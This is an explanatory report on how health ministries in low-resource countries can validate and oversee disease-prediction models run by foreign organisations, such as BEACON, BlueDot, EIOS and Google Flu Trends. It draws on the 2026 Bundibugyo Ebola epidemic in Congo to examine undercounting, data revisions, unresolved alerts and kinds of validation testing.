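# Validating and overseeing foreign-run disease prediction models in low-resource health systems

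## Predictive disease surveillance and the organisations that run it

Disease surveillance is the routine collection and analysis of health data to find and respond to outbreaks. In most countries the national health ministry runs it through clinics, a public health institute and a reference laboratory ("ministry" here includes the institute and the laboratory). Over the past two decades, universities, companies and international agencies have added computer models to this work. Some scan the news for signs of an outbreak, some estimate how many cases have not yet reached the official count, and some predict next month's dengue cases. Ministries in poorer countries often receive these outputs from organisations abroad that hold little of the ministry's data. Validating such a model means comparing its output with what happened, and overseeing it means having the authority to require that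 comparison and act on the result.

Surveillance systems collect data in two ways. In indicator-based surveillance, health facilities routinely count cases of defined diseases, such as measles and cholera, and report the totals, usually every week. Event-based surveillance collects reports of unusual illness from news, social media and communities before anyone has made a diagnosis. Weekly counts can show a trend, but only for the defined diseases and for patients who came to a clinic. A radio report of strange deaths in a village can arrive much earlier, but it may be only a rumour.

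### From a village clinic to the ministry

Health systems may not learn of an outbreak until days or weeks after the first person falls ill. In *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026) collected dates from ministries for 83 outbreaks in WHO's African region in 2024. The median time from the first illness to the first patient's arrival at a health facility was four days, and for a Marburg virus outbreak it was 18. In Uganda's 2022 outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, 26 of 43 early patients went first to private clinics with weak links to national surveillance, according to *The geography of waiting*, and about six weeks passed before anyone detected the outbreak.

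When a patient does reach the village clinic, the case report and the blood sample travel separately. The report can move quickly, and in the 2024 data the median outbreak was reported to the next level of the health system within a day. But the nurse first has to recognise that the case is worth reporting. Ghana defines a suspected yellow fever case as fever followed by jaundice within two weeks, so a patient who has not yet developed jaundice may be recorded as a probable malaria case.

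Blood samples for yellow fever testing often reach the laboratory late. Judson, Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness of yellow fever specimen collection and transport in Ghana, 2018–2022*, traced the samples of 6,447 patients. The median sample was taken four days after symptoms began and took five more days to reach the national laboratory. Only 41% arrived within the three days that WHO recommends, and the median journey exceeded that limit in all the northernmost regions. Health workers often hold samples back to send them in a batch. Once a sample arrives, Ghana's protocol allows the laboratory 72 hours for the test, and positive samples go on to Dakar for confirmation. *Evaluation of the sentinel yellow fever surveillance system in Uganda, 2017–2022* found that samples there waited a median of 37 days before dispatch, after which the trip itself took one day.

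Based on these medians, the ministry's epidemiologist gets a first laboratory result about two weeks after the first fever. The 2024 outbreaks look quicker, with a median of three days from sample to result, but that figure covers only outbreaks that ministries recognised and dated themselves, and leaves out clusters that nobody recognised. allAfrica (2026) reported in October that WHO's target is for every country to detect and understand new threats within 24 hours by 2030. A model that picks up a local radio report could help the ministry start looking sooner, but it would not shorten the time blood samples take to reach a laboratory.

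### Five kinds of model output

An event alert is a notice that something unusual may be happening in a place and that someone should check. BEACON, a public outbreak tracker that Boston University launched in April 2025, produces these alerts from observations that people send in and web pages that HealthMap, an older system at Boston Children's Hospital, collects automatically. A large language model translates the material, removes anything unrelated to disease, gives each item a risk score and drafts a report, and an expert then decides whether to publish it (Boston University, *BU Launches an Open-Source Infectious Diseases Monitoring Tool*). In its first year, BEACON published 2,187 reports on 181 pathogens (The Brink, *Measles, Cholera, and Mpox*, 2026).

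BEACON's staff also verify signals, mostly remotely, through "digital investigation" and sometimes conversations with people in the region (BEACON, 2026). In public health practice, verification also includes a field investigation and a laboratory test, which normally only the country concerned can carry out.

A nowcast estimates the present number of cases before reports are complete. BlueDot, a Toronto company that sells outbreak intelligence, published one for the epidemic of Bundibugyo virus disease (BVD, a form of Ebola disease) that began in Congo in 2026. *Estimating true size of the Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) uses the 14 cases that had crossed from Congo into Uganda by 9 June and data on how people move between the two countries. If roughly one case in 96 crosses the border, 14 crossings imply about 1,345 cases (14 × 96), twice the number that laboratories had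 confirmed.

BlueDot gave a 95% interval of 735 to 2,255. This is almost exactly the Poisson interval for a count of 14 (7.7 to 23.5) multiplied by 96, so it appears to account for chance variation in the count but not for uncertainty in the travel figure. The travel figure matters more. When BlueDot allowed for Uganda's closure of the land border on 21 May, the estimate doubled to 2,689, above the top of the original range.

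A forecast is an estimate of what will probably happen, which can be checked against later data. Laos produces dengue forecasts every week within its routine health information system. Climate data arrive daily, health facilities' counts arrive on Monday, the model runs on Tuesday, and alerts go to the provincial health offices that evening. This timetable comes from DHIS2's *Climate & Health at DAC2026*, an AI-drafted conference summary, which also notes that staff still had to start some steps by hand.

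A risk map ranks places by how much disease is expected, usually over a season or longer. The same conference summary describes one from Togo. The health ministry combined five years of malaria counts with rainfall records, calculated an outbreak threshold for each district, and mapped the districts that needed a longer campaign of preventive malaria medicine. It then used the maps to ask the Global Fund, a large international financier of malaria programmes, to pay for a fourth round of medicine in those districts. Such a map can influence funding for years, and a single week's case count can't show whether it was right.

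A scenario projection is an estimate of what would happen if stated conditions held. In September 2014, during the West African Ebola epidemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected up to 1.4 million cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 if neither the response nor people's behaviour changed. The figure was based on case counts to date and assumptions about how many patients were in isolation, and was corrected for unreported cases. Both the response and people's behaviour did change, so the much lower final count does not show whether the projection was good, although it would have shown that a forecast of the same size was wrong.

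### When an operator is foreign

A model's operator is the organisation that runs it and can change it, wherever its servers are. An operator is foreign to a ministry when it is not accountable to any authority in the ministry's country and the ministry cannot run, change or shut down the model without the operator's agreement. A ministry can always stop using a model's output, but the model will keep running and others can still use its output.

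A model with foreign funding is not necessarily foreign-run. Researchers at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana developed a model that identifies mosquitoes by the sound of their wings. British and Canadian government funders paid for it (Osongo, Granados and colleagues, 2025, *Opportunities for AI in Disease Surveillance*), but its operator is Ghanaian.

EIOS (Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources) is harder to classify. The World Health Organization (WHO) leads this event-based system from a centre in Berlin. WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources* reports that 120 countries and 30 organisations were using it by the end of 2025. They include 44 of the 47 countries in WHO's African region, according to ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), an interview with a WHO official. The official credits epidemic intelligence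 with cutting detection time from seven days to two. The software gathers articles from tens of thousands of online sources and sorts them by topic and place, largely with keyword rules. Analysts in each country read the sorted articles and decide what to check. WHO has also been developing automatic anomaly detection, which would let the system issue alerts itself.

The ministries that use EIOS do not control it. According to WHO's *Collaboration*, WHO provides the system "as a service", having developed its core with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and a private vendor, Adappt.ai, is gradually taking over maintenance and further development. In autumn 2025 WHO moved all users to a second version, stopped saving their work in the first, and announced that the first would close at the end of the year (EIOS, 2025). The newsletter with this announcement also introduced a single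 set of topic categories for all user groups.

EIOS users control their own filters, which greatly affect what they see. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) compared a filter covering 56 sources with one covering more than 1,000 at Germany's public health institute. Over two weeks, the narrow filter gave officers 1,138 articles to screen and the broad one gave them 35,546, for a slight gain in sensitivity and speed. A ministry with two analysts could miss an outbreak among that many articles, partly because of its own settings. EIOS still has a foreign operator, though, judged by who can run, change and stop the system. Governments that use it are also members of WHO and can press for changes there, which gives them leverage that a company's customers lack.

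BEACON is foreign to every ministry outside the United States, but its team has released its language model openly, so a ministry with enough computing power could run a copy. The copy would lack the HealthMap feed and the analysts who edit the drafts, and these probably provide most of BEACON's value. Since November 2025, BEACON's reports have flowed into EIOS, which is run from Berlin. An analyst in Accra may therefore read a report in EIOS that a model and an editor produced for BEACON in Boston. If the report is wrong, the analyst has to work out whether to tell the EIOS team or the BEACON team.

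BlueDot is a private company abroad that sells alerts, forecasts and risk assessments, but in Southeast Asia several organisations stand between it and the ministries. *ASEAN GPP BlueDot Project* (2015), a set of ASEAN Regional Forum slides, sets out a two-year project under a Canadian government programme to establish the company's system in the region. BlueDot has since supported ASEAN's disease surveillance centre in Jakarta, again with Canadian backing, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Asean Canada work together for health security* (2024). The centre uses the company's data in its own reports. A ministry that doubts one of those reports has no obvious contract to invoke, because the Canadian government and the Jakarta centre made the arrangements.

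Whether an operator is foreign depends on the country where its model is used. CDC is a national operator in the United States and a foreign one in Liberia. It released its 2014 Ebola model as a spreadsheet, so an official in Liberia could enter different assumptions and get different results. That official would then be the operator of their own copy, though the projection of 1.4 million cases reported in newspapers was CDC's.

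DHIS2 is mostly not foreign-run, although a team at the University of Oslo develops it. More than 80 low- and middle-income countries use this open-source health data software as their official system of record. According to DHIS2, each country runs a separate copy, owns the data in it, and can modify the code, while the Oslo team has no access unless the country grants it. O'Donnell (2026), writing from the Oslo centre in *Claude code research experiment*, reports that countries decide what to put in their databases without alerting the developers, so the team may not know what a copy is for. A forecasting tool called Chap extends this arrangement to models, which the ministry operates on servers that the country manages.

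A ministry that has the legal right to change a model but nobody able to do so has little more control than a customer. Mozambique has deployed Chap nationally, but Baltazar Kadrinho of its health ministry told the 2026 DHIS2 conference of "extreme dependence on partners" for maintaining it. Using DHIS2 does not guarantee national control either. Forty-three African countries also send weekly reports to a centralised regional platform that runs on DHIS2, and no single ministry is in charge of it.

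### Who holds what

Besides the operator and the ministry, most of these cases involve a funder and an international body, usually WHO. The funder pays for the model and sometimes for the ministry's use of it. The international body sets standards and administers the International Health Regulations (IHR), the treaty rules on reporting and verifying outbreaks.

| Party | Model | Inputs | Case data | Money | Legal authority |
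|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Code, settings, log of past outputs | News feeds, travel and climate data | Published totals, or what a ministry agrees to share | Grants or fees | Ownership and contract rights |
| Ministry | Outputs only, unless it runs its own copy | Some, such as routine counts | Clinic records and laboratory results | A small budget, often with donor support | Power to investigate and declare an outbreak at home |
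| Funder | None | None | Reports from grantees | Decides what continues | Grant conditions |
| International body | Sometimes its own, as with EIOS | Open sources | What countries report | Member contributions and grants | Can ask a state to verify a report under the IHR |

WHO is both the operator and the international body for EIOS, so a ministry with a complaint about the system would take it to the same organisation that asks the ministry to verify outbreaks.

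Detecting an error requires both the prediction and the outcome, which are often held in different countries. For the Ghanaian village, the outcome is a test result in Accra, and any prediction is in a log in Boston, Toronto or Berlin. If an alert named yellow fever and the samples come back negative, the ministry knows that this alert was wrong, but without the operator's log it cannot tell whether one alert in five is wrong or one in five hundred. If the samples are positive and no alert came, the ministry knows that the model missed an outbreak, but the operator, the only party able to find and fix the fault, may never hear of it. If the samples are still in a clinic refrigerator, neither the ministry nor the operator has an outcome to check the model against.

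## The case data a model is checked against

Evaluators usually check a disease model against the ministry's case counts and laboratory results, which leave out many infections. The reporting fraction is the share of infections that appear in official counts. In August 2026, three months after Congo declared its BVD epidemic, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) put that share at 30 to 40%, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may be 3 times larger than official count* (2026). If that was right, a model that matched the official count exactly would have missed more than half of the infections.

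### How an infection becomes an official case

An infection reaches the official count only if the patient seeks care, a health worker suspects the disease, someone takes a sample, the test detects the virus, and the result reaches the office that compiles the figures. If 70% of the infected people who reach each of these five steps get through it, the count includes about 17% of infections (0.7⁵).

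The official count of Ebola cases in Congo's epidemic missed patients at several stages. Bundibugyo virus often causes milder illness than the more common Ebola virus, with little bleeding, so patients and nurses have less reason to suspect Ebola. Yap Boum of Africa CDC gave this as one cause of the undercount, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak may be three times the official size*. WHO's regional director for Africa said that clinicians had mistaken some early cases for malaria and typhoid, and that fear kept some people away from health centres once they knew of the outbreak (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*, 2026).

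At least 30 people died between the start of May and 19 June in Kigonze, a camp for displaced people in the city of Bunia, and camp officials called the death rate unprecedented. Nobody could confirm the cause because patients or their relatives had refused testing, according to Reuters' *At least 30 deaths at Congo camp show Ebola could be spreading* (2026). Clinics also left suspected cases unreported. In July, reporters followed a surveillance doctor whose area had a million people, and they visited clinic after clinic where the records contained suspected cases that staff had never reported. Health workers also complained of late results (Reuters' *A day in the life of Congo's overstretched Ebola surveillance teams* (2026)).

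### Accurate about reports or accurate about disease

Growth in the official case count equals growth in infections multiplied by the change in the fraction of infections reported, and the two cannot be separated using the count alone. Suppose 1,000 people catch a disease every week, and a new laboratory raises the number the ministry counts from 300 to 600. A model that forecast 600 predicted the reports accurately, but infections did not double.

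Much of the rise in Congo's confirmed count in May was probably due to laboratories working through a backlog. The national reference laboratory had confirmed eight cases by 15 May, and Zomahoun, Boyd and colleagues (2026) reported in *Notes from the Field* that Congo had 363 as of 2 June. The count doubled about every three days, which is too fast for a disease that can take up to three weeks to cause symptoms. Mongabay reported that at one point in late May the authorities had 1,077 suspected cases and only 121 confirmed ones.

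The official death rate also rose. Ten of the 85 patients confirmed in Congo and Uganda by 21 May had died, or 12%, according to WHO (2026). By 2 December Congo had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, or 49.5% (WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026)). The May rate was probably lower because most confirmed patients had only recently fallen ill and many people had died before anyone tested them, rather than because the virus was less deadly then. A model that used the 12% rate to calculate infections from deaths would have produced roughly four times too many infections.

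Accurate predictions of reported cases are still useful. A laboratory manager ordering test kits needs to know how many samples will arrive, which depends on reporting as much as on disease. But a ministry deciding whether an outbreak is over needs to know about infections, including unreported ones. Reporting also varies between places, so a risk map built from case counts may rank one district high because it has a good laboratory and another low because surveillance teams cannot reach it.

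Even without a model, a ministry can sometimes tell that its reporting fraction is low. Xinhua reported that in August, fewer than 10% of newly detected BVD patients were already on a list of known contacts. Most had therefore caught the virus either from someone contact tracers had missed or from a known patient whose contacts nobody had listed. This shows that there was an undercount, but not how large it was.

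### How Congo found the 2026 epidemic

On 5 May 2026 WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining area in Ituri province in north-eastern Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. The provincial laboratory in Bunia then tested 20 samples from Rwampara, another part of Ituri, with the standard Ebola cartridge for its Xpert machine, an automated device that detects viral genetic material. All 20 were negative (WHO, 2026). The cartridge does not detect Bundibugyo virus (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026, *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*).

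The samples then went to the national reference laboratory in Kinshasa, the Institut National de Recherche Biomédicale (INRB), which uses broader tests. Eight of the first 13 it tested were positive for an Ebola-type virus, and sequencing identified Bundibugyo. The ministry declared the outbreak on 15 May, when 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths were already on record. The same day, Uganda confirmed the virus in a Congolese man whose sample had been taken at a private hospital in Kampala on 11 May and who had died there on 14 May.

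The negative results in Bunia were correct for the virus that the cartridge detects. If staff had dismissed the alert because of them, the ministry would have recorded a false alarm in Ituri and might have lost more weeks. Anyone reading the results could not have noticed the mistake without knowing which test the laboratory had used.

The first official estimate of the delay was too short. The earliest suspected patient known to WHO was a health worker who fell ill on 24 April. WHO described a four-week gap between the first symptoms and laboratory confirmation, though the dates it gave are less than three weeks apart. An early analysis of virus genomes, cited by Bhadelia and colleagues, found that the virus had been spreading for at least a month and a half. On 10 August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, WHO said that sequencing led by an INRB virologist dated the start of the outbreak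 to February.

The genomes show when the sampled viruses last shared an ancestor. The epidemic cannot have begun later than that, but it may have begun earlier if some branches died out or were not sampled. Modellers at the US CDC instead simulated outbreaks until these matched the number of deaths. They dated the virus's jump from animals to between late January and mid-February, according to *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026) from ECDC, the European Union's disease control agency. The CDC team assumed that each patient infects about 2.5 others at the start, compared with an estimate of 1.4 from Congo's 2012 outbreak of the same virus. A lower figure would make the estimated start earlier, because a slower-spreading virus would take longer to cause the same number of deaths.

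An epidemiologist on the official inquiry told Reuters in June that the virus had been circulating for four to six months before 15 May, which would put the start between mid-November and mid-January. He also said investigators had not established whether a pastor who died untested in Mongbwalu had been infected. February is the better-supported start date. Even if the epidemic started at the end of that month, the alert of 5 May came more than two months later.

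### Four alerts that nobody resolved

If the virus was spreading in February, event-based systems may have picked up traces of it in March and April. Bhadelia and colleagues, who run Boston University's BEACON tracker, searched its reports for that period and found four that described illness resembling a viral haemorrhagic fever, the group of diseases that includes Ebola.

| Date | Place | Illness | Tests | Public outcome |
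|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Beni, North Kivu, Congo | One suspected Ebola case | No published result | None |
| 10 March | Bulape, Kasaï, Congo | One death after vomiting blood; similar symptoms in neighbours | Ebola test negative, according to unofficial reports | None |
| 30 March | Mpanda, Burundi | 35 people ill, five dead | Negative for five haemorrhagic fever viruses and for more than 200 pathogens | Genetic sequencing still pending |
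| 22 April | Kapoeta East, South Sudan | Three suspected cases | Negative for Ebola, Marburg, yellow fever and Rift Valley fever viruses | None |

Bhadelia and colleagues claim that the four episodes followed the same course, in which patients had symptoms of a haemorrhagic fever, an investigation began, the first tests were negative, and the public record ended with no cause identified. They argue that follow-up breaks down once laboratories have ruled out the usual pathogens, and they ask for an urgent second look at all four. They say they are not claiming that any of the patients had BVD. They note that Kasaï is far from Ituri, that common infections can look like haemorrhagic fever, and that health authorities may have unpublished results.

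The evidence supports the claim about follow-up better than it supports any link to the epidemic. The team chose the signals after the outbreak, knowing what to look for, and gives no comparable count for an earlier period, so four signals may be normal for two months in this region. The team also writes that the region often has clusters that nobody diagnoses. The negative results for Ebola virus are hard to interpret because the paper does not name the assays. A test like the one used in Bunia would also have missed any Bundibugyo virus in Kasaï or South Sudan.

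The circumstantial grounds for suspicion are strongest for Beni. Epistorm's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus* (2026), a risk assessment from a group led by Northeastern University in Boston, ranked it as the most likely destination for an infected traveller from Ituri. This ranking would be a good reason to test any stored sample from the patient, but it is not evidence that the patient had the virus. The ministry acknowledged the case on the evening of BEACON's report, but no test result ever became public.

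BEACON therefore cannot score its alert. If the Beni patient had BVD, the alert came two months before the epidemic's official discovery and was BEACON's most valuable of the spring, but if the patient had malaria, it was a false alarm. An operator could count every unresolved alert as a near miss while a sceptical ministry counted each as a false alarm, and neither could prove the other wrong.

Suppose an operator has issued 100 alerts, of which investigators confirmed 30, ruled out 20 and never settled 50. Among the settled alerts, 60% were right. Among all 100, the share could be as low as 30%, if every unsettled alert was wrong, or as high as 80%, if every one was right. For BEACON's four signals alone, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

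Unsettled alerts may also differ from settled ones. Laboratories can settle alerts for malaria and yellow fever fairly easily because they have tests for them, while a rare virus is more likely to produce repeated negative results. Dropping unsettled alerts from the score would therefore remove many of the outbreaks ministries most want early warning of.

The score also depends on what the alert is taken to mean. BEACON asked for information about an undiagnosed cluster in Burundi, where 35 people in two villages did fall ill. The alert was right if it meant that something unusual was happening and needed checking, but it has not been scored as a warning of haemorrhagic fever. The operator and the ministry need to agree on the meaning before they start counting, because the same alert can be a success under one definition and a failure under the other.

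### Estimates of the true size

Within days of the declaration, modelling groups abroad began estimating how many infections the official count had missed. Researchers at Imperial College London, working with WHO and regional health authorities, used two methods. One scales up from the cases that had travelled to Uganda, as BlueDot did in June. The other works back from deaths. In an illustrative calculation, if 40% of patients die, 88 deaths imply that 220 people had fallen ill long enough ago to have died. If cases double in the time between first symptoms and death, the total has already reached 440. Imperial College London's *Imperial researchers estimate scale of Ebola outbreak in DRC* (2026) gives a similar range of about 400 to 800 cases by 16 May, against an official count of 336 suspected cases.

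Epistorm used the same two patients in Uganda, simulating outbreaks of many sizes and keeping the sizes consistent with two detected cases abroad. Epiforecasts, a group that includes modellers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, combined suspected cases, confirmed cases, deaths and the cases in Uganda in one model, which it reruns as new figures appear. A language model drafted the code and analysis, and the named researchers reviewed them, according to Epiforecasts' *BVDOutbreakSize* (2026).

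| Estimate | Date | Infections | Official count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial | 16 May | 400–800 | 336 suspected | 1.2–2.4 |
| Epistorm | 18 May | 773 (237–1,811) | 516 suspected | 1.16 (0.4–2.7), as given by ECDC |
| Imperial, update | 20 May | 400–900 | 516 suspected | 0.8–1.7 |
| Epiforecasts | 13 June | 2,321–8,011 | 782 confirmed | 3.0–10.2 |
| INRB with Imperial and others | 20 August | 10,000–15,000 | 5,105 confirmed | 2.0–2.9 |

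The table's May and June figures use different official counts, so they are not evidence that reporting got much worse. Imperial divided its estimate by suspected cases, and Epiforecasts divided its estimate by confirmed ones. Imperial's estimate would be 50 to 100 times the eight cases that INRB had confirmed by 15 May. Suspected cases also include people with other diseases, so Imperial's update (McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues, 2026) could put the low end of the true total below the number of suspected cases without contradiction.

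ECDC published a ratio of 1.16 for Epistorm, but Epistorm's 773 infections are 1.5 times the 516 suspected cases in its own report. To get 1.16, ECDC must have divided by about 667, a number it does not give. The only figure of that size in Epistorm's report is 668, the number of contacts that tracers had identified. That may be a coincidence, or ECDC may have used a case count from another day. A ministry official who wanted to check the ratio would have to reconstruct it.

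The estimates agree partly because they share data. Imperial's travel method and Epistorm's simulation rest on the same two patients. McCabe and colleagues argue that agreement between their own two methods strengthens the case for a substantial undercount, which is reasonable because deaths and travellers are separate kinds of evidence. But missed deaths would lower one estimate and missed travellers would lower the other, so the two could agree and both be too low.

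Epistorm tested one of these weaknesses. When it assumed that Uganda had detected only half of the infected travellers, its median estimate rose from 773 to 1,350. But its main range, 237 to 1,811, seems to leave out uncertainty about travel, as BlueDot's did. The range implies that about one infection in 290 leads to a case abroad, while BlueDot's rate a few weeks later was one in 96. The rates cover different periods, so they are not strictly comparable, but BlueDot's rate would have put Epistorm's median at about 260.

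Death counts may be less reliable than the Imperial team assumed. Gravediggers in Bunia buried far more people than the official Ebola death records account for, according to Reuters' *Ebola death toll in Congo far higher than official figures suggest* (2026). Reuters analysed satellite images of cemeteries in Ituri and found about seven times as many excess deaths (deaths above the normal number for the time of year) in Bunia in mid-2026 as official Ebola deaths, according to a summary in Leral.net's *RDC* (2026). Some of these excess deaths will have had other causes, including untreated illness among people afraid of clinics, so the true number of Ebola deaths is probably less than seven times the official one.

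By July, WHO was saying that the outbreak could be at least two to four times the official figures (allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026)). Africa CDC's August figures are not quite consistent. If surveillance had detected 30 to 40% of cases, the 5,105 confirmed cases would imply about 12,800 to 17,000 infections. The model Africa CDC cited at the same briefing estimated 10,000 to 15,000 infections, which would mean surveillance had detected 34 to 51%. Kyeng Mercy of Africa CDC told reporters that the models had caveats and that the main point was that too many cases were going undetected.

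None of these estimates can be scored like a forecast of next week's count, because nobody has counted the infections. An antibody survey could eventually show how many people had been infected, at least among the survivors. Until then, a ministry should avoid checking a model against counts corrected with the model's own output. Epiforecasts' model, for example, estimates the reporting fraction. If a ministry used that fraction to correct its counts and then compared them with the model, the two would agree even if both were badly wrong.

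### Counts that change after publication

A data revision is a change to a count that the ministry has already published. It may come from late reports, corrected errors, or a decision that a patient did or did not have the disease. Congo's suspected count rose from 746 on 21 May to a peak of 1,077, and the authorities then revised it down. Suspected patients leave the list after a positive test, because they become confirmed cases, and also after a negative one, so a fall like this does not mean that the epidemic is shrinking. Epiforecasts' early estimates drew most of their information from the suspected series, which stopped being published before the confirmed series did.

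Global.health's *Ebola BVD* (2026), a briefing from a project that compiles open outbreak data, lists the problems its curators found in daily reports from Congo's public health institute. The last report to give suspected cases by health zone, the local unit of the health system, had data to 27 May and a total of 906 suspected cases. In report 59, the zone figures for Ituri added up to 1,706 confirmed cases, but the provincial total was 1,772, and some zones had fewer cases than in the previous report. The curators left that report out. In report 69, the confirmed count jumped because officials had merged provincial databases. The institute published no reports for 28 and 29 July, and the zone figures were missing for four days in August.

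A model evaluator who did not know this history would have thought a correct forecast of new infections was far too low on the day of report 69. The ministry's data managers knew the cause of the jump, but operators abroad could learn it only because the institute had included a sentence explaining the merger.

Cleaning official data can introduce artificial patterns. When an official report mentions a death without identifying the patient, Global.health's curators assign it to the most recent case in that zone with no recorded outcome, and they often use the report date as the date of death. This keeps the totals usable, and the curators disclose it. But a model that learned the time from confirmation to death from these records would in many cases learn the curators' rule, and would predict that patients die on the day of their diagnosis.

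Two groups can also work from different versions of the case data in the same week. McCabe and colleagues gave 516 suspected cases and eight confirmed as of 20 May, while Epistorm gave 516 suspected and 33 confirmed as of 18 May. A later reader comparing their estimates cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the methods unless both teams kept the data they used. Epiforecasts publishes a copy of its input file with each release, so anyone can rerun an old estimate on the figures available at the time.

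### What a ministry needs to record

The ministry holds most of the information that would prevent these problems, but often in forms that nobody can use later. It needs to record the name of the assay and the viruses it can detect next to every test result. It also needs the number of suspected patients, the number who gave a sample, and why the others did not, such as refusal, death or a lack of kits. Without the number tested, 121 confirmed and 1,077 suspected cases could mean that BVD was rare among the suspected patients or that the laboratory had hardly started testing. INRB's eight positives out of 13 samples pointed strongly to BVD, but 13 were too few to show how many of the suspected patients had it.

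Each count needs two dates, the day it refers to and the day it was published. The ministry should never overwrite an old version, and should add a short note giving the reason for any change, such as late reports, reclassified patients or a merged database. An evaluator can then compare a forecast with both the count known at the time and the final count. Congo already has part of such a record, because a team at INRB copies the institute's daily reports into a public repository that outside modellers use. The repository contains only what is in those reports, so it has no suspected cases by health zone from after the institute stopped publishing them.

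An alert log should record each alert's source, the dates it arrived and was investigated, the tests used and the outcome, which may be "unresolved". The entry for 5 May would have read "20 samples negative on the Ebola cartridge; Bundibugyo not excluded; open" until staff closed it on 15 May with INRB's results. Staff should mark an alert as ruled out only when they have found another cause, or when the tests they used could have detected the suspected one. The log should also include outbreaks that no model flagged, so that the ministry can count misses as well as false alarms.

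Keeping such a log would cost far less than the laboratory work behind it, and sharing the outcomes need not reveal patients' names. For BEACON to score its 9 March alert, the ministry would have to add one line giving the assay and result for the Beni case.

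## Validating a model in the country where it will be used

A ministry with dated case counts can test a foreign model before relying on it. How much the test shows depends on how much the test data differ from the data used to build the model, and on whether the test repeats the conditions of real use. Google's flu model passed its first test in the United States, but in at least one Latin American country its estimates later tended to fall when flu rose.

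### Four kinds of test

Internal validation tests a model on data from the same places and years as the data used to build it. For example, the operator might withhold every tenth week while building the model, then predict the withheld weeks. This can reveal overfitting, where the model fits chance patterns in its data that will not recur. A model with 96 inputs and 104 weeks of data could match those weeks almost perfectly and be useless for predicting week 105. But the withheld weeks come from the same clinics and winters as the rest, so a good result is weak evidence that the model will work next year or in another country.

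External validation tests a model on places, periods or populations other than those it was built on. Temporal validation uses a later period in the same place, and geographic validation uses a different place. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from the number of people searching for flu-related topics, did well in a temporal validation in the United States. Google fitted the model to CDC's figures for 2003 to 2007 and tested it on the following winter. The average correlation between the model's estimates and CDC's figures across nine regions was 0.97, where 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no relation. But one ordinary winter could not show how the model would do in an unusual one. In early 2013 the model overestimated the flu peak by more than 140%, according to *Using web search queries to monitor influenza-like illness*.

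In prospective validation, the operator records each prediction before anyone knows the outcome, so hindsight cannot influence it. The process also exposes practical faults, such as late data. But it tests the model only on what happens during the validation period. A year without cholera can reveal a cholera model's false alarms but not whether it would have detected an outbreak.

| Test | Data | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
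|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Withheld data from the same places and years | Overfitting | Failure in a new year or country |
| Temporal | A later period in the same place | Patterns that did not last | Failure elsewhere, or in events absent from the period |
| Geographic | Another country or district | Dependence on one place's climate, clinics or habits | Future change, or inputs that would have arrived late |
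| Prospective | Outcomes that do not yet exist | Hindsight, late data, software faults | Failure in events that did not occur during the test |

None of the four tests reveals an error that the model shares with the reference data, such as a remote district's missing cases.

### A flu model for Mexico, released untested

Google launched Flu Trends for the United States in November 2008. In April 2009, as swine flu spread in Mexico, Google published a version for Mexican states after public health officials asked for help, according to its *Experimental Flu Trends for Mexico* (2009). Two Google engineers wrote that they "would prefer to validate this data" but were releasing an early version because it might help during the outbreak (InformationWeek's *Google Tracking System Suggests Swine Flu Is Spreading*).

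Releasing the Mexican model was defensible in an emergency, and Google labelled it experimental. But officials at the time had no way to judge what its curves meant. Government Technology's *Google Expands Flu Tracking to Mexico* reported that flu in Mexico appeared lower than in many past years, while the InformationWeek headline presented the same system as a sign that swine flu was spreading. Government Technology also reported that Google had not checked the Mexican version against CDC's surveillance results, as it had the American one. The right check for Mexico was the Mexican health ministry's own data, not CDC's.

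### Google Flu Trends in eight Latin American countries

Google Flu Trends eventually covered 29 countries, and Google closed it in 2015. The first published assessment for most of Latin America came out in January 2017. *Evaluating Google flu trends in Latin America* (Pollett, Boscardin and colleagues, 2017) examined Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. The team wrote that nobody had published such an assessment for any low- or middle-income country. For each country, they calculated one correlation between Google's weekly estimates and the weekly share of laboratory specimens that tested positive for influenza, over about 200 weeks from January 2011 to December 2014. Countries report those laboratory results to FluNet, a WHO database.

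The correlations ranged from 0.91 to −0.53. Mexico had the best match, followed by Uruguay, Argentina, Chile, Brazil, Peru, Bolivia and Paraguay, so the highest correlation was presumably Mexico's and the lowest Paraguay's. Where the correlation was −0.53, a ministry that sent out antiviral drugs whenever Google's estimate rose would often have sent them at the wrong time.

Pollett and colleagues found that the model's estimates generally matched laboratory results best in temperate countries, where flu comes every winter, and worst in tropical ones, where its timing is irregular. They also used permutation tests to measure how much of the match came from the seasons alone. These tests shuffle one of the two series, for instance by pairing one year's searches with another year's laboratory results, and check how much correlation remains. If a lot remains, the model may be tracking winter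 rather than influenza. The team found substantial autocorrelation, meaning that each series largely repeats its own pattern, and concluded that the estimates were not fully specific to influenza.

Climate makes both the good and the bad results weaker evidence of how well the model works. Coughs and colds also peak in winter, so a model that counted searches about any winter illness would do well in Uruguay. It would fail in a tropical country, where people with a fever may be searching because of dengue. Climate doesn't explain the whole ranking, though, because Mexico, much of which is tropical, came first, while Paraguay, which is mostly subtropical, came last. Differences in how steadily each country tested patients may also have mattered, because a share based on few specimens varies a lot from week to week.

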